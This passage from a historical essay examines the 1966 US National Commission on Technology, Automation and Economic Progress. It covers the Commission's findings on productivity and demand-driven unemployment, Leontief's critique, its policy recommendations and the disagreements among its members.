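Bell later wrote, in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*, that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory," because productivity had made no spectacular jumps. He had served on the Commission, so he was also defending a position he had taken at the time. Martin Ford, in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), thought the forecast of declining work was premature rather than wrong, and pointed to stagnant wages and other trends that began in the 1970s and 1980s. But the signatories had told Johnson that events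 would force radical measures "in the very near future," and Bell was right on that point.

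## What the 1966 Commission found on the disputed points

Congress gave the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress about a year to settle questions on which Diebold, the memorandum's signatories and their critics had lacked facts. It asked the Commission to assess the pace of technological change, forecast which workers would lose their jobs over the next ten years, and recommend what governments should do. President Johnson named fourteen members in December 1964, with Howard Bowen, an economist and the president of the University of Iowa, as chairman. From January 1965 they met two days a month, heard witnesses and ordered studies from outside experts. Their conclusions are in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

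The members included leaders from both labor and business. The union leaders were Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes, a former president of the Machinists. The executives included Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments and Philip Sporn of American Electric Power. Another member, Whitney Young, directed the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. John Snyder, a manufacturer who had warned loudly about lost jobs, died in April 1965, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM replaced him. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

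Neither Diebold nor any of the memorandum's signatories was a member of the Commission, although it cited a study that Diebold's firm had prepared for Beirne's union. Some members had already taken a public position. In 1962 the economist Robert Solow had listed automation among the problems that did not worry him, in an essay excerpted in *52 Years Ago* (Solow, 2014), and Daniel Bell attacked the memorandum while the Commission was still sitting. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), Reuther had stood between those who blamed unemployment on weak demand and those who blamed automation, which makes his signature on the Commission's report more informative than Solow's.

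### The pace of technical change

The Commission knew of no direct way to measure technological change, so it relied mainly on productivity, which also depends on workers' schooling, health and equipment. Output per hour in the private economy rose by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming lowers the postwar rate to 2.5 percent, which removes more than half of the increase. Farm productivity grew by 5.7 percent a year while farm output grew by 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964.

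The Commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased and might increase further, but that there had been no sharp break and probably would not be one in the next decade. It did not dismiss the public's sense of upheaval, since with growth of 3 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years, compared with 36 at the prewar rate. The members declined to say whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power.

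This evidence is weak because the signatories had dated the surge to 1960, and a single trend for 1947 to 1965 averages any such surge with thirteen earlier years. Leon Keyserling, formerly President Truman's chief economic adviser, raised a related objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books in November 1965. He agreed with Bell that automation need not prevent full employment, but he thought the recent, faster gains in key industries were a better guide than long averages, and he expected those gains to continue or accelerate. They did not, at least for the economy as a whole. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) puts productivity growth at roughly 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, which makes a lasting surge after 1960 unlikely, and growth slowed markedly after 1973.

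In one study for the Commission, Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 24 between the wars and 14 after 1945. In another, Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than before. Lynn's striking result rests on just 20 cases divided among three periods, and his list of successes leaves out inventions still waiting for a market. Bell had given the example of atomic power in The New York Review of Books. People predicted in 1946 that it would transform the energy supply, but almost twenty years later it could barely compete with coal.

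The Commission gave more weight to the length of the delays than to whether they were shrinking. If a discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect, most of the technology that would matter by 1975 already existed in recognizable form. The members therefore had some basis for a ten-year forecast, although Lawrence Williams of Cornell had told the Senate that nobody could make one accurately.

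Charles Silberman, a journalist at *Fortune*, had been much more dismissive of the alarm. His January 1965 article opened by charging that social scientists had "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated" automation's effect on employment. He pointed out that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process. According to the Kirkus review of his later book, *The Myths of Automation*, he argued that young people were unemployed mainly because there were suddenly so many of them, and that the share of blue-collar workers was rising. The Commission's figures support him on the growing number of young workers, but they show that the share of manual workers fell over the longer run, from 41 percent of the employed in 1947 to 36 percent in 1964.

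Critics on the left were furious. Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* accused Silberman and writers in *Look* and *The New York Times* of distorting the facts. Jack Ludwig (1966) made the better objection that one side described what full automation could do, while the other replied with what limited automation had done so far. This is a fair criticism of Silberman's evidence, which all concerned the first ten years of computers. It is weaker against the Commission, which made no claims beyond 1975, and it does not defend the signatories' forecast, since they had told Johnson to expect the crisis very soon.

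### How fast the economy had to grow

The Commission summarized its finding on the cause of unemployment as "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs and where, while total demand mostly determined how many people were out of work at any time and for how long. The Commission treated these as separate questions, though people often confused them.

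If productivity rises by 2.8 percent in a year, the Commission's estimate for the whole economy including government, the same people working the same hours can produce 2.8 percent more. If the labor force also grows by 1.9 percent, as the Commission expected for the next five years, output has to rise by about 4.7 percent to keep unemployment from rising. Average hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year, which spreads the work among more people and lowers the required growth to 4.3 or 4.4 percent. The Commission put it at more than 4 percent and noted that the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

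The postwar record fits this account:

| Period | Average growth of output a year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1953 | 5.2% | Stood at 2.9% in 1953 |
| 1953–1960 | 2.4% | Rose to 5.6% by the end of 1960 |
| 1960–1965 | 4.6% | Fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965 |

*Commentary* had calculated that output needed to grow by roughly 6 percent a year, largely because it assumed the fast productivity growth of 1960 to 1963 would continue. Between 1960 and 1965, unemployment fell even though output growth averaged well under that rate.

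The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960. That would have brought growth to only 2.8 percent, although the usual growth in productivity and the labor force would have required about 4 percent. The calculation works only if productivity was growing more slowly than its trend, at under 2 percent a year. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that productivity rose faster than usual in the late 1950s. It is a bigger problem for anyone who blamed machines, because it means unemployment rose while output per hour was growing rather slowly. Weak demand could account for both, since firms with idle capacity often keep workers they do not fully need.

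The arithmetic can't prove that weak demand was the cause, because it would hold whatever the cause was. Better evidence came from the tax cut of early 1964. If unemployment had been mainly structural, the extra spending should have left the least educated behind. The Commission reported the opposite for 1965:

| Schooling | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
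| High school diploma only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The least educated gained most, even in proportion to where they had started. The tax cut does not explain all of this improvement, because new programs such as the Job Corps helped some of them and the figures leave out people who had given up looking for work. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the unskilled had become unemployable. Solow had reached a similar conclusion from different evidence, as Bell reported in The New York Review of Books. He found that during the 1950s unemployment had not become more uneven across regions, and its distribution among occupations and industries had not changed. Such changes would be expected if new technology were leaving particular groups without work.

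### Taxes, war and the fall in unemployment

Unemployment was 3.8 percent when the Commission's report appeared, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. Some forecasters had expected it to reach 10 percent in 1965, the Detroit Free Press later reported.

The Commission credited tax cuts and other budget policies with bringing the unemployment rate down from 5.4 percent to about 4, and expected the Vietnam War to reduce it further. The timing supports this account, because the large increase in American troops came only in the second half of 1965. After that, the effects of the tax cut and the war are difficult to separate. Donald Michael had asked in The New York Review of Books whether the American economy could have full employment without a war, and the years after 1965 can't settle that question because the country was at war. The signatories had also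 expected military jobs to decline, which proved wrong for the rest of the decade.

The source of the spending matters less to the narrower dispute over automation. War spending creates jobs by raising demand, and if machines had made workers redundant, extra demand of any kind should have done little for them. The Commission's members were still uneasy about the politics, and wrote that the country must never again combine "wartime prosperity and peacetime unemployment."

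Recent writers mostly side with the Commission. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, suggests that the episode may hold a lesson for people who again fear automation while unemployment is low. According to Lawfare, strong growth in the 1950s and 1960s helped millions of people move into service work, whereas the computerization that sped up during the recessions of the early 1980s and 1990s left more lasting displacement. That comparison supports the Commission's view of demand, though the machines and the industries had also changed. Baker argues that fast productivity growth raised most people's wages after the war because institutions, above all strong unions, spread the gains, a condition the Commission did not stress.

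### The queue for jobs

The Commission also had to explain why, if demand set the number of jobs, the same kinds of people kept missing out. It compared the labor market to a shape-up, the old practice on the docks of picking the day's workers from a waiting crowd. Employers rank applicants by how attractive they seem and hire from the front of the line. They may judge by ability, but also by race, sex or age, and they use diplomas as a rough screen. When demand is weak, employers stop hiring before they reach the back of the line, and the people there stay unemployed. As demand rises, employers hire from further back.

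Diebold had blamed high unemployment among the unskilled on a failure of education and training. The Commission held that schooling determines a person's place in the line for jobs but not how many people employers hire. A course in machine repair may get one man a job, but if the number of openings has not changed, he gets it ahead of somebody else. In the Commission's view, the least educated were falling behind because more people were now ahead of them in line, as the share of workers with a high school diploma had risen from 43 to 57.5 percent between 1952 and 1965. It also noted that Japan and Western Europe ran advanced industries with much less schooling than the United States.

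The Commission's findings gave Diebold's view some support. It ranked education second only to an adequate supply of jobs, and thought training would matter more as employers began to run short of skilled people and prices came under pressure. It could not say with confidence whether demand for highly educated workers was outrunning supply. The results of 1965 show that many, but not necessarily all, of the people at the back of the line could do the available work.

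The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 18.3 million more jobs by 1975. It expected the number of unskilled laborers to stay at about 3.7 million and the number of professional and technical workers to grow by more than half. The forecast for laborers was some comfort to people who feared that unskilled work would vanish. But the Bureau had assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1975, so the projected total depended on the government managing demand well and could not be used as evidence that it would.

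Under the same projections, if nonwhite workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times as high. The signatories had called promises of jobs to Black Americans a hoax. The Commission did not accept that such jobs were disappearing, but its projections implied that economic growth alone would not be enough to provide them.

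The Commission made less progress on the figure Diebold had most wanted, the number of people automation displaced. In 1964, 14.1 million people were unemployed at some point, and between a third and a half of them, roughly 5 to 7 million, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. That was far more than the average of 3.9 million out of work at any one time. But they had lost their jobs for many reasons, including changes in consumer taste and companies moving, and the Commission could not say how many had lost them to machines.

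### Leontief's horses

The most serious criticism came from the economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He thought the Commission had defined unemployment in a way that already implied the remedy. If unemployment means demand has fallen short of what the country could produce at full employment, the answer must be more demand.

Leontief asked readers to imagine a commission on the employment of horses in 1907. The number of American horses had long been growing, and their working hours were getting shorter. A staff economist would have projected both trends forward and recommended enough spending to keep the growing herd at work. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived. Output per horse on farms soared because so few horses were left, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved their jobs. Leontief argued that machines can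 lower the value of labor itself, and that the important question is then how to divide income between workers and the owners of capital. He did not predict that people would be displaced as horses were, since people vote and would not allow it. David Ricardo had come to accept in 1821 that machinery could do workers lasting harm.

The fable shows that the Commission's reasoning could fail, but not that it was failing in 1966. If machines had been replacing workers as they had replaced horses, tax cuts should have raised sales without much hiring. Instead, the tax cuts had just led to a great deal of hiring, especially of people with little schooling, and Leontief offered no figures to suggest that this would soon change. His argument about prices was stronger. Extra spending may go into higher wages and prices instead of jobs, and he noted that many recent wage settlements had gone far beyond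 the government's 3.2 percent guideline. The Commission had urged the country not to fight inflation with unemployment, but it said little about other ways to fight it, and inflation did rise in the later 1960s.

### What the Commission wanted done

Leontief liked the recommendations better than the diagnosis, and called them "imaginative and comprehensive." Taylor, looking back in 2014 on Conversable Economist, found many of them fairly extreme by the standards of his own time. They drew on ideas from several sides of the earlier dispute:

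| Subject | What the Commission recommended | Closest earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the start of 1967 | The economists' case for the 1964 tax cut |
| Public jobs | A five-year program, beginning with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs | The memorandum's public works |
| Education | Fourteen years of free public schooling, and chances to retrain throughout life | Diebold's education and training |
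| Job matching | A national computer system to match vacancies with job seekers | The 1962 advisory committee's call for information on job openings |
| Declining areas | Permanent help for families who move, and new regional development programs | Diebold's measures to restart growth |
| Income | A floor under family income | The memorandum's guaranteed income |
| Oversight | A body of private citizens to follow social change and suggest policies | Diebold's "continuing" guidance |

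The Commission proposed public jobs for people whom employers would not hire even in good times. It estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million workers with fairly low skills. They would earn at least the federal minimum wage, with a possible exception for the young. The program would cost $4,000 a job, compared with $5,000 to $6,700 for the memorandum's public works. The Commission wanted a permanent program in an economy with plenty of jobs, whereas the memorandum's signatories had seen such work as a transition to an economy with few.

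The Commission and the signatories came closest to agreeing on income support, though for different reasons. The Commission found that fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance, and that recipients lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earned. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would reduce payments more gradually as earnings rose. This would cost from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year, depending on the minimum income it guaranteed. The signatories had wanted a guaranteed income because they thought jobs were running out. The Commission expected nearly everyone to earn a living and wanted a minimum income for those who could not, and it justified the expense by pointing to the country's growing wealth.

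The Commission rejected any attempt to hold back productivity as "utterly self-defeating," which ruled out the licensing of machines that the signatories and the office workers' union had wanted. On this it fully agreed with Diebold. It was less willing to leave employers alone than he might have liked, and complained that the United States was the only industrialized country that let large plants close without notice. President Johnson had also asked the members to consider working hours, but after long discussion they could not agree and made no recommendation on the shorter workweek.

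### Where the members disagreed

None of the signed comments challenged the finding that weak demand had caused the high unemployment. Reuther, Beirne and Hayes, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, complained that the report lacked urgency, but they agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically solvable and said the real obstacles were political. Sporn and Haggerty thought the report paid too little attention to the good that technology had done. Leontief suspected that the members had put agreement ahead of everything else, and the silence on working hours suggests he had a point. Still, the three union leaders had little reason to accept the finding on demand if they thought automation was to blame.

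The commissioners disagreed more openly about who should run employment services and local development. The Commission wanted the federal government to take over the state employment offices, which Sporn feared would bring "a general level of mediocrity." It also proposed that the Federal Reserve's regional banks lead local development. Sporn and the three union leaders opposed this, and Sporn called the whole section's analysis superficial.

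The commissioners disagreed most sharply over the standing citizens' body, the recommendation closest to what Diebold had asked the Senate for in 1964. Sporn thought an official group that monitored society and studied its goals would deny "the essence of a free society." Reuther, Beirne and Hayes, joined by Bell and Young, thought the proposal far too timid. They wanted voluntary national economic planning like that practiced in Western Europe, in which government, business and unions would work from shared forecasts and set priorities together.
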